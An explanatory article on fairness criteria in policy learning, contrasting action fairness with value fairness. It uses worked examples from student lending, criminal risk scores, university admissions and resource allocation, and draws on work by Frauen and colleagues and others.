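# Action fairness and value fairness in automated decision policies

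## What is an automated decision policy, and how is its worth to people measured?

An automated decision policy is a rule that turns what an organisation knows about a person into a decision about that person. A bank may use one to approve loans, an employer to screen applicants, and an employment office to assign job seekers to courses. Researchers distinguish two ways a policy can be fair to groups such as women and men. Under action fairness, people from different groups who are in the same situation receive the same decision. Under value fairness, the groups get similar average utility from the policy. Action fairness does not guarantee value fairness, because the same decision can help one person a great deal and help another only a little, or even harm them.

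Action fairness and value fairness are criteria in policy learning, the field that uses data to find the rule that would best serve a stated goal. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from the statistics of cause and effect.

### A lender and its applicants

A lender deciding on student loans has information about each applicant, such as school grades, intended subject and perhaps credit history. These are the covariates, X. The applicant's gender is the sensitive attribute, S, which defines the groups to compare when judging fairness. X usually contains information about S. If women and men tend to choose different subjects, for example, the subject is a proxy for gender, and a lender that deletes the gender column still has a good deal of information about gender.

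The action, A, is the lender's decision, which is 1 if it grants the loan and 0 if it refuses. The outcome, Y, is a later result of that decision, such as the applicant's salary.

In *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*, Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023) write a policy as a function π(X, S), the probability that a person with characteristics X and S gets the loan. If the lender makes a definite yes-or-no decision for each person, the policy takes only the values 0 and 1. Any value in between means the decision is made by lottery. In the conference version of the paper, Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2024) suggest that the probability could instead express uncertainty about the decision, but the calculations below are valid only if the lender draws lots.

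Terms vary by field. *FairITR* (Chen, Qian and Chen, 2026) uses the term "individualized treatment rules", where a treatment can be any intervention, medical or not. Economists also tend to call the action a "treatment". In this literature, "policy" means a decision rule, whether or not a government made it.

### Two outcomes, of which anyone sees one

Each applicant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is the salary that would follow if the lender granted the loan, and Y(0) is the salary that would follow if it refused. The loan's treatment effect is the expected Y(1) minus the expected Y(0) for people with the same X and S. It may be close to zero for someone whose parents would have paid for the degree without the loan, large for someone who could not study without it, and negative for someone who gives up a decent job for a degree that leads to lower-paid work.

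Nobody can observe both potential outcomes for the same person. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. The child has one test score at the end of the year, and no further measurement can produce the score they would have had on the other programme.

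We can still estimate averages. As Holland explained, people who received a treatment provide information about the average of Y(1), and people who did not provide information about the average of Y(0), as long as the way they came to be treated does not bias the comparison. This condition can easily fail for student loans. If a loan officer picks the strongest applicants, the borrowers would have earned more than the rejected applicants even without a loan, so simply comparing the two groups' salaries overstates the loan's effect. If the officer also held women to a higher standard, the records reflect that too. Frauen and colleagues designed their method for records like these, produced by an earlier and possibly discriminatory policy, but estimating the averages reliably from them requires further assumptions.

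Holland held that a cause must be something to which a person could have been exposed or not exposed, so schooling can be a cause but race and gender cannot. On this view, only the action has an effect, and the sensitive attribute just sorts people into groups. The counterfactual version of action fairness departs from this view because it compares a person with the same person had their gender been different.

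### Policy value and group value

The policy value is the average outcome in the whole population if the lender follows the policy:

V(π) = E[π(X, S) · Y(1) + (1 − π(X, S)) · Y(0)]

For each applicant, the formula weights the outcome with the loan, Y(1), by the probability that the policy grants the loan, and the outcome without it, Y(0), by the probability that the policy refuses. It adds the two, and E averages the sums over all applicants. The policy value is a causal quantity because it depends on both Y(1) and Y(0), and the records show at most one of them per person. It describes what would happen under a rule that the lender may never have used, and it cannot be calculated directly from past loan records.

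The group value, V with a subscript s, is the same average over one sensitive group only, such as the average outcome among women if the lender follows the policy. The value gap is the difference between two groups' values under the same policy. The policy value is an average of the group values, weighted by the size of each group, so it is a poor guide to how a minority fares. Frauen and Feuerriegel (2022) give an example in *Fair policy learning from observational data*, a set of slides for a talk. A treatment helps men and harms women, most of the population is male, and the policy can use only age, which is unrelated to gender. The policy with the highest value will tend to treat people, which leaves women worse off even though the policy doesn't use gender.

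With the treatment effect written τ(X, S), the formula for policy value rearranges into something easier to think with:

V(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X, S) · τ(X, S)]

The first term is what people would have if the lender turned everyone down, and no policy can change it. The lender controls only the second term. If it can choose any rule, the best one is to lend to everyone with a positive treatment effect and to nobody with a negative one. This is the simplest case of the unrestricted policy, the policy with the highest value without a fairness condition. The lender may still face other limits, such as a budget or the need for a rule simple enough for staff to apply by hand, and the unrestricted policy is then the best one within those limits. Frauen and colleagues note that it may happen to satisfy a fairness criterion, though in practice it generally will not.

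Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, leave out the first term and measure a policy's value as its gain over treating no one. This doesn't affect which policy has the highest value, because the missing term is the same for every policy, but it can greatly affect comparisons between groups. Suppose that women in the lender's market earn less than men whether or not they get a loan, and that the loans raise both groups' salaries by the same amount on average. The value gap is zero if value is measured in gains, but if it is measured in levels, as Frauen and colleagues do, the gap equals the full earnings difference that existed before any loans were made. A cap on the gap in levels therefore requires the policy to make up for inequality it did not cause. That may be the purpose of a public scholarship scheme, but it is much harder to justify demanding it of a private bank.

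### Whose outcome?

The mathematics does not specify what Y is, so value fairness measures what a policy is worth to people only if Y is something those people care about. Frauen and colleagues use Y for the lender's profit in the lending example that introduces their general problem, but for the change in a student's salary in the worked example at the back of the same paper. If Y is the lender's profit, equal group values mean that the lender makes as much money per female applicant as per male applicant, which few people have in mind when they worry about fairness to women.

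One way to handle this is to combine everything into a single number. Athey and Wager treat Y as a utility, such as the benefit to the person minus the cost of the treatment. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, instead keep two outcomes separate, one that the decision maker wants to maximise and one for judging fairness. In their motor insurance application, these are the company's revenue and the customers' welfare. In their job training application, the two outcomes are the same. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026), in *First-See-Then-Design*, also give the decision maker and the people subject to the decision separate utilities. They point out that the same decision can have different utility for people in different groups. For example, wrongly refusing a loan harms someone more if they have nowhere else to borrow.

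Two outcomes, one for the lender and one for applicants, describe a commercial lender better than a single outcome does. With one outcome, the policy value is the weighted average of the group values, so a policy that raises one group's value without lowering another's also raises the policy value. With two outcomes, the policy value is no longer this average, so a policy can benefit the lender while lowering the value for both groups.

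A group value is still an average, so a policy that makes some women much better off and others worse off can have the same group value as one that helps all of them a little. Chen and colleagues mention an approach by Fang and co-authors that keeps a lower quantile of the outcomes above a set minimum, which protects the people who do badly, whatever their group.

### Judging a decision and judging a prediction

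Most work on algorithmic fairness is about predictions, such as whether a loan applicant will repay. The lender can check these predictions against what happened, at least for the people it lent to, and count how often they were wrong for women and for men. A policy is harder to evaluate because, as Chen and colleagues observe, the right decision for a person depends on what would have happened under the alternatives, and the data show only what happened under the one that was chosen. Policy learning also has a different aim. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) describes ordinary classification as an attempt to replicate historical patterns, whereas policy learning is prescriptive and assigns treatments to bring about a better result.

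Even a very good forecast of repayment doesn't settle whether to approve a loan. Gupta and colleagues derive the repayment probability above which a profit-seeking lender should approve one, and it depends on what the lender gains from a good loan and loses on a bad one. How much applicants benefit is a separate question. Using a German credit dataset, the researchers first looked for policies with the best available trade-offs between accuracy and a standard fairness measure, equal approval rates among those who would repay. They then scored the same policies by the lender's profit and the applicants' utilities. Compared with policies chosen on profit and utilities from the start, these policies covered only a small region of what was possible, and often a poor one.

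Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, attribute the problem to the standard measures' assumption that a decision is worth the same to everyone who receives it. For example, a medical treatment may help patients who have a certain disease and harm everyone else through its side effects. A measure that compares how many people in each group get the treatment counts it as the same benefit to the sick and to the healthy. Wilms and Heitz instead use a small table that states how good or bad each combination of decision and true condition is for the person. This is close to the potential outcomes approach, since for a patient whose condition is known, the "treated" entry corresponds to Y(1) and the "untreated" entry to Y(0). The table suits cases in which the condition is settled before the decision, but whether a student ends up in a well-paid job depends partly on the loan.

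A policy can be unfair in the decisions it makes or in the consequences of those decisions. Bian and colleagues give the example of a government training programme that admits people from different groups equally. Some of those admitted have no transport, or have relatives to care for, and drop out or benefit less, so the job placements are unfair even though the admissions were fair. Bearth and colleagues describe the reverse case. Suppose unemployed women gain more from vocational training and unemployed men from computer courses. A policy that maximises employment will then send every woman to vocational training and every man to a computer course. Gender alone decides who may take which course, even though each group gets the one that helps it most.

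The decision maker also has much less control over consequences than over decisions. A lender can always make its decisions identical across groups, for example by treating every applicant alike. But it can influence salaries only through the loans it grants, and there may be no way of granting loans that would make two groups' salaries equal.

### Where the two names come from

Frauen and Feuerriegel had already used the terms "action fairness" and "value fairness" in their slides, but the terms reached more readers through a 2023 preprint by Frauen and colleagues. The paper appeared in 2024 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main venues. The underlying ideas are older. Frauen and colleagues present action fairness as the counterpart, for decisions, of demographic parity, a criterion from prediction research under which each group receives positive predictions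 at the same rate. They draw their two versions of value fairness from work on dividing up scarce resources. In the preprint, they said they were introducing these notions, but in the conference version they more modestly describe them as existing notions tailored to policy learning.

Later papers use these terms with some changes. Bearth and colleagues use both but focus on action fairness, which they apply to Swiss programmes for the unemployed. Chen and colleagues credit Frauen and colleagues with introducing action fairness and extend it from two possible actions to any number. Bian and colleagues keep the term "action fairness" but call value fairness "outcome fairness". Their formal definitions of outcome fairness are stricter because they compare individuals, while Frauen and colleagues compare group averages.

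Bearth and colleagues write that most existing research on fair policy learning focuses on value fairness, while Bian and colleagues write that most of it focuses on action fairness. Neither group gives a count. The literature review by Bian and colleagues fits Bearth and colleagues' claim better, since four of the six earlier works it describes deal with outcomes or welfare. But three of those four protect the people with the worst outcomes, which is different from comparing the average outcomes of women and men. If value fairness required that comparison, there would be far fewer studies of it than Bearth and colleagues find.

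## What does it mean to give equally situated people the same decision?

Researchers use "action fairness" for three different requirements. Under the conditional version, people with the same covariates get the same decision whatever their group. Under the independence version, the groups must also receive each decision equally often. Under the counterfactual version, a person gets the decision they would have received as a member of the other group. A policy can meet one of these requirements and violate another.

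### Same covariates, same decision

Bian and colleagues write the conditional version as

π(a | s, x) = π(a | s′, x)

Here π(a | s, x) is the probability that the policy takes action a for someone in group s with covariates x. The equation must hold for every action, every x and every pair of groups. A lender can guarantee this by deleting gender from the information its policy uses. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) call the same idea anti-classification, a term from legal scholars.

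Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for student loans, and that 40 of the women and 80 of the men want to study engineering. The lender knows only each applicant's subject and gender. It lends to every engineering applicant and to nobody else. The rule doesn't depend on gender, so it meets the conditional version. But 80% of the men and only 40% of the women get a loan, because the subject is a proxy for gender.

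Bian and colleagues call the conditional version "equal opportunity" and cite a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and co-authors for it. This is confusing, because Hardt's equal opportunity is a criterion about errors. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with university admissions, where truly qualified applicants must have the same chance of admission in every group. The university can check this only if it knows who was truly qualified, whereas the conditional version involves only the covariates. The engineering rule passes the conditional version but could easily fail Hardt's criterion, for example if many of the women who would repay a loan want to study something else.

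### Same rates in every group

Frauen and colleagues define action fairness more strictly. Their policy must not be a function of S, and it must also satisfy

π(X) ⫫ S

The symbol ⫫ stands for statistical independence, which here means that knowing an applicant's chance of a loan reveals nothing about the applicant's gender. The engineering rule does not meet this condition.

If the lender knows nothing useful except each applicant's subject, almost every rule gives women and men different average chances of a loan. Let p be the chance for engineering applicants and q the chance for everyone else. Women's average chance is 0.4p + 0.6q and men's is 0.8p + 0.2q. These are equal only if p = q, so the lender has to give every applicant the same chance, such as 60% if it can afford 120 loans. It has more rules to choose from if it also knows something unrelated to gender. In the worked example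 at the back of Frauen and colleagues' paper, high grades are as common among women as among men, so a policy that uses only grades meets both the conditional and the independence version, and the example doesn't show how the two differ.

The ban on using S is also necessary. Without it, the lender could give 60 loans to women and 60 to men. It would lend to all 40 female engineering applicants, draw lots among the other women for their remaining 20 loans, and draw lots among the 80 male engineering applicants for the men's 60 loans. The rates would be equal, but a woman who applied for engineering would be certain to get a loan, while a man who did would have a 75% chance. Corbett-Davies and Goel cite a proof that the most useful way to equalise rates is to set a different threshold for each group.

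Frauen and colleagues' prose doesn't match their definition. In the preprint, they say that people who differ in the sensitive attribute but are otherwise equal should receive the same action, which is the conditional version. They then restate this "in other words" as independence. They give the example of a woman and a man with the same academic subject having the same chance of a student loan. The engineering rule passes that test but fails the definition. In the conference version, they rewrote the paragraph above the definition but kept the example in the introduction. A reader who relied on the example would overlook the proxies that Frauen and colleagues warn about in the same introduction.

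### The same person in the other group

The counterfactual version allows for the possibility that gender has shaped the covariates themselves. Write X′ for the covariates that a person in group s with covariates x would have had in group s′. The policy must then satisfy

π(a | s, x) = π(a | s′, X′)

Bian and colleagues illustrate this with Nancy, who applies to a university with a test score of 59. They suppose that her score would have been 50 if she had been a man, because of the downstream effects of gender. The university meets the counterfactual version if Nancy's chance of admission as a woman with a score of 59 equals her chance as a man with a score of 50.

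Nobody can observe the 50 that Nancy would have scored as a man. Wang and colleagues describe the usual way of inferring it. The analyst works out which part of Nancy's score does not come from her gender, then changes her gender and recalculates the score with that part held fixed. Bian and colleagues do this with group averages. Suppose women average 64 on the test and men average 55. Nancy is 5 points below the women's average, so as a man she would be 5 points below the men's average, which gives 50. This calculation attributes the whole gap between the averages to gender and assumes that gender has the same effect on everyone's score. If women score higher only because those who apply are a more select group than the men, the calculation still counts the gap as an effect of gender.

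With these numbers, a single pass mark of 55 violates the counterfactual version, because Nancy gets in with 59 but would have been rejected with 50. The university could instead admit everyone who scores no more than 6 points below the average for their own gender, which sets the pass mark at 58 for women and 49 for men. This policy satisfies the counterfactual version but violates the conditional one, because it admits a man with 52 and rejects a woman with the same score. When gender shifts the scores, a university that uses pass marks cannot satisfy both versions.

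Whether separate pass marks are fair depends on why the scores differ. If Nancy's extra 9 points reflect things she knows, the university is ignoring that knowledge. In other cases the measurement is wrong. Wang and colleagues worked with data from PowerED, a trial in which a learning system divided counsellors' time among patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week it chose between a recorded call of under 5 minutes, a longer recorded call and a 20-minute live call with a counsellor, based partly on the pain that patients reported. Wang and colleagues cite research suggesting that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, despite being more sensitive to pain. If so, a system that responds equally to equal reports will give Hispanic patients too few live calls, and adjusting their scores corrects an error. The counterfactual formula treats this case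 and Nancy's the same way.

### Measuring a violation

Few policies meet any of these versions exactly, so researchers measure how far a policy falls short. For the conditional version, Bian and colleagues take each person's covariates, calculate the probability of the action for both genders, square the difference and average the squares over everyone:

E[(π(X, 1) − π(X, 0))²]

The 1 and 0 stand for the two groups. The counterfactual version compares each person's actual probability with the probability for that person's estimated counterfactual covariates.

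Frauen and colleagues use two measures of independence. In simulated data, they take the difference between the policy's average probabilities for the two groups. In data from a health insurance experiment, they use Spearman's rank correlation between gender and the policy's probabilities. This measure ranks people by their probability and is zero if women and men have the same average rank.

These measures can disagree sharply. The table applies them to two of the lender's rules, each of which hands out 120 loans.

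| Rule | Mean squared difference | Gap in lending rates | Rank correlation with gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every engineering applicant gets a loan | 0 | 40 percentage points | 0.41, favouring men |
| 60 women and 60 men get loans, engineers first | 0.08 | 0 | 0.04, favouring women |

The last entry is not quite zero because the women's and men's probabilities have the same average but are spread out differently. Independence also rules out such differences, so it is stricter than equal rates whenever a policy uses lotteries.

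A measured gap may also be due to chance when a group is small. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) shows that audits of small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, often flag differences that are just noise. Ferrara instead tests whether a gap is larger than chance would explain, and identifies the group sizes at which the data are inconclusive.

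Equal rates can hide unequal treatment too. A model may favour women on one feature and penalise them on another, so that the two effects cancel out. To detect this, Ferrara trains a second model to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to their result. If it predicts better than chance, the groups are being treated differently. The engineering rule would fail this check, because the contribution of an applicant's subject helps predict their gender. For the conditional version, Ferrara has a separate test that doesn't require access to the system's internals. It removes whatever the other features can explain from both the ranking and the sensitive attribute, then measures any remaining association between the two.

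### Who decides which covariates count?

The conditional version takes the covariates as given, so a decision maker can satisfy it and still discriminate through the choice of covariates. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to lend less to a minority. It judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history, which lets it turn down creditworthy people who live in relatively high-risk areas. The bank treats all applicants from the same neighbourhood alike and never looks at race. The literacy tests that kept many Black Americans from voting until the 1960s also didn't mention race.

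A ban on proxies would not solve this. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that nearly every commonly used covariate is somewhat correlated with group membership, and that even a strongly correlated one, such as education in hiring, may be a legitimate ground for a decision. Lawyers tend to call a covariate a proxy if the decision maker intends it as a substitute for the protected trait, but this definition is hard to apply to an algorithm.

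In *Learning Optimal Fair Policies*, Nabi, Malinsky and Shpitser (2019) draw a graph of what causes what and mark each path from the sensitive attribute to the decision as permitted or forbidden. Their example is a hotline for reports of child abuse, whose staff decide whether to send a caseworker. Race must not affect this decision directly, but it may be acceptable for race to affect it through behaviour or circumstances that predict abuse and that staff ought to consider.

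If A is the decision and M stands for these permitted circumstances, the direct effect of race is

E[A(s, M(s′))] − E[A(s′)]

The first term is the average decision if families belonged to group s but had the circumstances they would have had in group s′. The second is the average decision if they belonged to group s′ and had those same circumstances, so circumstances cannot account for any difference between the two terms. The policy must keep the difference at zero or within a small tolerance.

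In these terms, the conditional version forbids only the direct path and permits every path through a covariate, while the counterfactual version forbids all the paths. Nabi and colleagues allow any choice in between. They leave that choice to policymakers, legal experts, bioethicists or the public, and do not defend a particular one. The choice can make a large difference. When they applied the method to American defendants awaiting trial, they permitted the path from race through prior convictions. In most of the settings they tried, the resulting policy narrowed the racial gap in detention without closing it, and they note that forbidding this path as well would have narrowed the gap further. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that Black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested and convicted at different rates, which is an argument for forbidding the path.

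Frauen and colleagues object that the method requires exact knowledge of the causal graph, which people rarely have. This is a serious practical weakness. But the independence version needs no graph only because it rules out every association between the decision and the group, including ones most people would accept.

### The case for action fairness

The basic argument is that a decision maker should treat like cases alike. If a lender approves a man's application and refuses an identical one from a woman, it owes her a reason other than her gender.

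Consistency also makes decisions easier to contest. A woman who suspects discrimination can ask the lender to rerun her application with the gender changed, and a count of past decisions is enough to reveal unequal rates. Neither check requires estimating how a loan would affect an applicant's salary. The counterfactual version lacks this advantage because two experts with different causal models could disagree about whether Nancy would have scored 50 or 60 as a man, and no record could show who was right.

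The conditional version also protects people from being treated worse because of what others in their group do. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention car insurers that charge men more because men and women have different accident rates, a practice economists call statistical discrimination. A careful man pays more because other men are careless, and he can do nothing about it. But all prediction relies on the records of similar people, and a careful driver with a long commute also pays more because of other people who drive a lot. So this argument needs a further premise, that gender and race are worse grounds for a decision than mileage, perhaps because people do not choose them or because of how others have used them in the past.

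### When the same score means different things

Corbett-Davies and Goel mainly object that two people with the same covariates may be in different situations. Their evidence comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10 without regard to gender. In Broward County, Florida, under 50% of women with a score of seven reoffended, compared with over 60% of men with the same score. Across the scale, women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower. These figures count only recorded offences, so part of the difference could come from how the police treat women and men.

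A judge who detains everyone with a score of seven or more satisfies the conditional version. But this judge detains women with a seven and releases men with a six, even though the men are more likely to reoffend. Suppose the benefit of preventing a crime is twice the harm of detaining someone. Detention is then worthwhile for people whose risk is at least 50%. Among defendants with a score of seven, the men reach that threshold and the women don't, so the judge should detain the men and release the women. The conditional version forbids this. According to Corbett-Davies and Goel, a court that took gender into account could detain fewer people, particularly women, without reducing public safety.

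The independence version is no better here, since it would require the judge to detain women and men at the same rate despite their different risks. Wang and colleagues object to equal admission rates for the same reason when one group of applicants is actually better qualified.

A defender of the conditional version can reply that the covariates are incomplete. Gender is informative at a score of seven only because the score leaves something out, and if the court could measure the missing factor directly, it could ignore gender without losing accuracy. This is right in principle, but in many places women reoffend less often than men with the same criminal history, age and substance use, so the usual risk factors are not enough.

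The alternative is to redefine "equally situated". Corbett-Davies and Goel would generally treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimate of risk even if it depends on gender. Wisconsin uses separate risk assessment tools for women and men, a practice the state's supreme court accepted in 2016.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between equal treatment and treatment as an equal, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), supports this approach. Equal treatment means getting the same share of some benefit or burden as everyone else, while treatment as an equal means getting the same concern and respect. Dworkin imagines a parent with two children, one of whom is dying of a disease that makes the other merely uncomfortable. Tossing a coin for the last dose of medicine would give the children equal chances, but it would not show equal concern. Similarly,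 a court that knows its scores overstate women's risk, but still detains women and men by the same cut-off, gives women equal treatment without treating them as equals.

But under this redefinition, people are equally situated whenever they are alike in everything that bears on the best decision, so the unrestricted policy already satisfies action fairness. A lender that grants every loan with a positive expected benefit gives the same decision to any two people with the same expected benefit, even if it uses gender to estimate that benefit. Action fairness restricts a policy only if some facts about people must be ignored even when they are informative. Dworkin's distinction does not determine which facts those are. A man with a score of seven could also say that the court fails to treat him as an equal if, because of what other men have done, it detains him but releases a woman with the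 same record. And Corbett-Davies and Goel's argument applies to any trait that improves the prediction, including race, which many people who accept separate scores for women and men would not want to use.

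## What does it mean for a policy to serve every group equally well?

Researchers have defined value fairness in three ways. The equal-value rule caps the gap between groups' average outcomes. The max-min rule maximizes the worst-off group's average outcome. A third definition, by Bian and colleagues, requires people with the same covariates to have the same expected outcome, whatever their group.

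### Three definitions

The equal-value rule and the max-min rule come from Frauen and colleagues. A policy satisfies the equal-value rule if, for every pair of groups s and s′,

|Vₛ(π) − Vₛ′(π)| ≤ α

The decision maker chooses the cap, α, and then looks for the policy with the highest policy value among those that stay within the cap. The cap has the same units as the outcome, Y. If Y is a yearly salary, a cap of $2,000 lets the average salaries of women and men differ by up to that amount.

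Under the max-min rule, the decision maker picks the policy that maximises

minₛ Vₛ(π)

which is the lowest of the group values. (The sentence that introduces this rule in the preprint has "minimizes", but the formula is right.)

The two rules can disagree. Suppose women earn 34,000 dollars on average and men 42,000 under one policy, while both earn 33,000 under another. If the gap is capped at 2,000 dollars, the equal-value rule excludes the first policy and allows the second. The max-min rule selects the first, because the worse-off group earns 34,000 rather than 33,000. The equal-value rule therefore permits levelling down, closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other.

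Bian and colleagues' condition is

E^π(Y | s, x) = E^π(Y | s′, x)

for every x and every pair of groups, where E^π is the average if the decision maker follows π. In their university example, women and men with the same test score must be equally likely to graduate with honours. There is a counterfactual version too, under which Nancy, with her score of 59, must be as likely to graduate with honours as she would have been as a man with a score of 50.

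This condition is harder to meet than the equal-value rule because it applies separately to every combination of covariates, but it doesn't guarantee equal group values. In the student loan example, 40 of the 100 women and 80 of the 100 men apply to study engineering. If engineers of either gender go on to earn 50,000 dollars and everyone else earns 40,000, the policy meets Bian and colleagues' condition, but women average 44,000 dollars and men 48,000. Whether this gap is unfair depends on whether subject choice is an acceptable reason for it. Action fairness involves much the same dispute over covariates.

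In *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2022) require the decision maker to make this choice explicit. One of the six questions in their framework is which features give people a moral claim to equal consideration. A lender might decide, for instance, that only people who would repay have such a claim, and so compare women with men only within that group.

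### "Envy-free" means something else in economics

Frauen and colleagues call the equal-value rule "envy-free fairness". Economists call a division envy-free if nobody prefers another person's share to their own. Boehmer and Kreisel (2026), in *Fair Allocation with Initial Utilities*, write this as

uᵢ(Xᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(Xⱼ)

where Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the shares of persons i and j, and uᵢ is the utility that i gets from a share. Both sides use i's own utility, so nobody has to compare i's utility with j's. The equal-value rule does need such a comparison.

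A policy can satisfy either of these two ideas while violating the other. Suppose that vocational training gives unemployed women ten extra months in work and a computer course gives them two, while men gain two months from either. If women get vocational training and men get the computer course, the assignment is envy-free because nobody would want to swap, but women gain eight months more than men. If the employment office reverses the assignment, both groups gain two months and the gap disappears, but every woman envies the men because she would have gained more from vocational training.

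"Equitability" would have been a better name for value fairness. In the study of fair division, it means that everyone gets the same utility from their own share. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for comparisons of group averages.

### When the max-min rule adds nothing

Frauen and colleagues prove that the max-min rule may require nothing of a lender. Their Lemma 1 assumes that the lender can use gender and choose any lending policy.

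1. Women's group value depends only on the decisions about women, and men's only on the decisions about men.
2. The lender can therefore find the best policy for women and the best policy for men separately, and combine them into one.
3. Under the combined policy, each group has the highest value it could have under any policy. Nothing can raise the lowest group value further, so the combined policy satisfies the max-min rule.
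4. The policy value is a weighted average of the group values. As these are all at their maximum, so is the policy value, and the combined policy is an unrestricted policy.

A lender that maximises the policy value can thus satisfy the max-min rule without lowering that value. Other policies, including bad ones, may also satisfy the rule. If women can average at most 34,000 dollars and men 42,000, a policy that gives women an average of 34,000 and men only 35,000 also satisfies it.

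The worked example at the back of Frauen and colleagues' paper shows how weak the rule can be. The outcome is 1 if a student's salary rises, 0 if it stays the same and −1 if it falls. A loan helps men with high grades and harms everyone else, so the unrestricted policy lends only to men with high grades. Men and women then both have an average outcome of 1. This policy gives every loan to a man, yet it satisfies the max-min rule and, even with a cap of zero, the equal-value rule.

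The max-min rule can be useful without action fairness, which stops the lender from giving each group its own policy, if the lender's budget is limited. Frauen and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the rule is useful only in combination with action fairness. Suppose that 100 women and 100 men apply for loans. Without a loan, each woman would earn 30,000 dollars and each man 36,000. A loan adds 4,000 to a woman's salary and 6,000 to a man's. If the lender can afford 200 loans, it lends to everyone, which satisfies the max-min rule.

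If the lender can afford only 100 loans, each loan to a woman means one fewer for a man. The unrestricted policy gives all of them to men, who gain more from a loan, and women's average stays at 30,000. The max-min rule gives all of them to women, which raises their average to 34,000, and men's average stays at 36,000. The average across all applicants is 36,000 under the unrestricted policy and 35,000 under the max-min rule. The proof fails at step 2 because the lender cannot afford to combine the best policy for women with the best policy for men.

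Budgets like this are common. Bian and colleagues analysed an entrepreneurship programme with 335 applicants and found that the best policy was to admit everyone. The policy had to select among applicants only after they capped the number of places at 179, the number the programme had actually filled.

Step 1 can also fail when a policy can't be chosen for one group alone. For example, a filter on a factory chimney cleans the air for everyone downwind. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) is about environmental policies of this kind, where a decision maker has to trade one group's benefit against another's.

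The lemma also requires a single outcome. If the lender maximises profit while the max-min rule applies to applicants' welfare, the lender's best policy may not be best for either group. The lender may still lose little utility by following the max-min rule. Using the German credit data, Gupta and colleagues found that a lender with separate thresholds for each group could keep about 98% of its maximum utility under a max-min objective. It kept less than 75% when the gap between the groups was closed completely.

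### Levels, gains and shortfalls

One can also compare groups by shortfall, which is how far each group falls below the best it could have had. The table shows shortfalls, levels (the salaries people end up with) and gains over making no loans for different ways of sharing out the 100 loans. Amounts are averages in dollars.

| Loans to women / men | Salary, women / men | Gain, women / men | Shortfall, women / men |
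|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 100 | 30,000 / 42,000 | 0 / 6,000 | 4,000 / 0 |
| 40 / 60 | 31,600 / 39,600 | 1,600 / 3,600 | 2,400 / 2,400 |
| 50 / 50 | 32,000 / 39,000 | 2,000 / 3,000 | 2,000 / 3,000 |
| 60 / 40 | 32,400 / 38,400 | 2,400 / 2,400 | 1,600 / 3,600 |
| 100 / 0 | 34,000 / 36,000 | 4,000 / 0 | 0 / 6,000 |

Making salaries as equal as possible requires giving every loan to women. Equal gains require 60 loans for women and 40 for men, while equal shortfalls require 40 for women and 60 for men. An even split gives men larger gains but leaves women with smaller shortfalls.

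Mashiat and colleagues prove that the gap in gains plus the gap in shortfalls always equals the difference between the two groups' maximum possible gains. Here that difference is 2,000 dollars in men's favour, so the two gaps in each row of the table add up to 2,000 dollars. A policy can equalise both measures only if the groups would benefit equally, on average, from getting the best option. "Gain" is also ambiguous, since an extra 2,400 dollars is 8% of a woman's original salary but under 7% of a man's.

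Mashiat and colleagues found the same conflict in the records of a regional homelessness system that assigned households to emergency shelter, transitional housing or rapid rehousing. They measured a household's utility by its estimated chance of leaving homelessness for good. When they compared households with children to those without, the assignments favoured one group if they compared gains and the other if they compared shortfalls.

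Boehmer and Kreisel connect the choice between levels and gains to the older distinction between substantive and formal equality. Substantive equality, or equality of outcome, aims for people to end up equally well off, which usually means giving more to those who start with less. Formal equality aims to treat people equally regardless of where they start. Most research on fair division follows formal equality and ignores starting points, so Boehmer and Kreisel add an initial utility for each person. Their example is ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that runs mobile health programmes for new mothers and can make only a limited number of calls each week. It wants different demographic groups to be equally engaged with the programme after the calls, so it gives priority to mothers who were less engaged before.

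Comparing levels can set a target that no policy can reach. In the lending example, the gap never falls below 2,000 dollars, because no loan lowers a man's salary. Boehmer and Kreisel found a similar problem with envy. Indivisible items can always be shared out so that nobody envies anyone else by more than a single item if starting points are ignored, but this may be impossible when they are counted. Their example has four identical items and two people, one who starts at 1 and values each item at 3, and one who starts at 10 and values each at 10. If the poorer person gets three items and the richer person one, the poorer person ends up at 10 and is not envious by this standard. The richer person ends up at 20 but is envious, because even with one of the poorer person's items left out, the richer person values the other's starting point and remaining two items at 21. Every other division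 also leaves someone envious.

They therefore propose a weaker condition and a procedure that always meets it. The people who start lowest take turns choosing items, and each other person joins only once everyone already choosing has caught up with them. The decision maker must know people's starting points and be able to compare them. ARMMAN can estimate engagement from its records, but few organisations could do the same for well-being.

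The choice of measure also changes whether the policy in Frauen and colleagues' worked example treats the groups equally. The policy lends only to men with high grades. Both groups end up with the same average outcome, but the men gain 0.5 on average from the policy and the women gain nothing. Hertweck and colleagues count only the utility that people gain or lose through the decisions, so by their measure the policy does not treat the groups equally. It is still hard to say what the lender should do differently, because a loan would make the women worse off.

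### Whose utility counts?

In Frauen and colleagues' simulated loan applications, Y could be the lender's profit. The max-min rule would then maximise the lender's profit from its less profitable group, which does not help that group.

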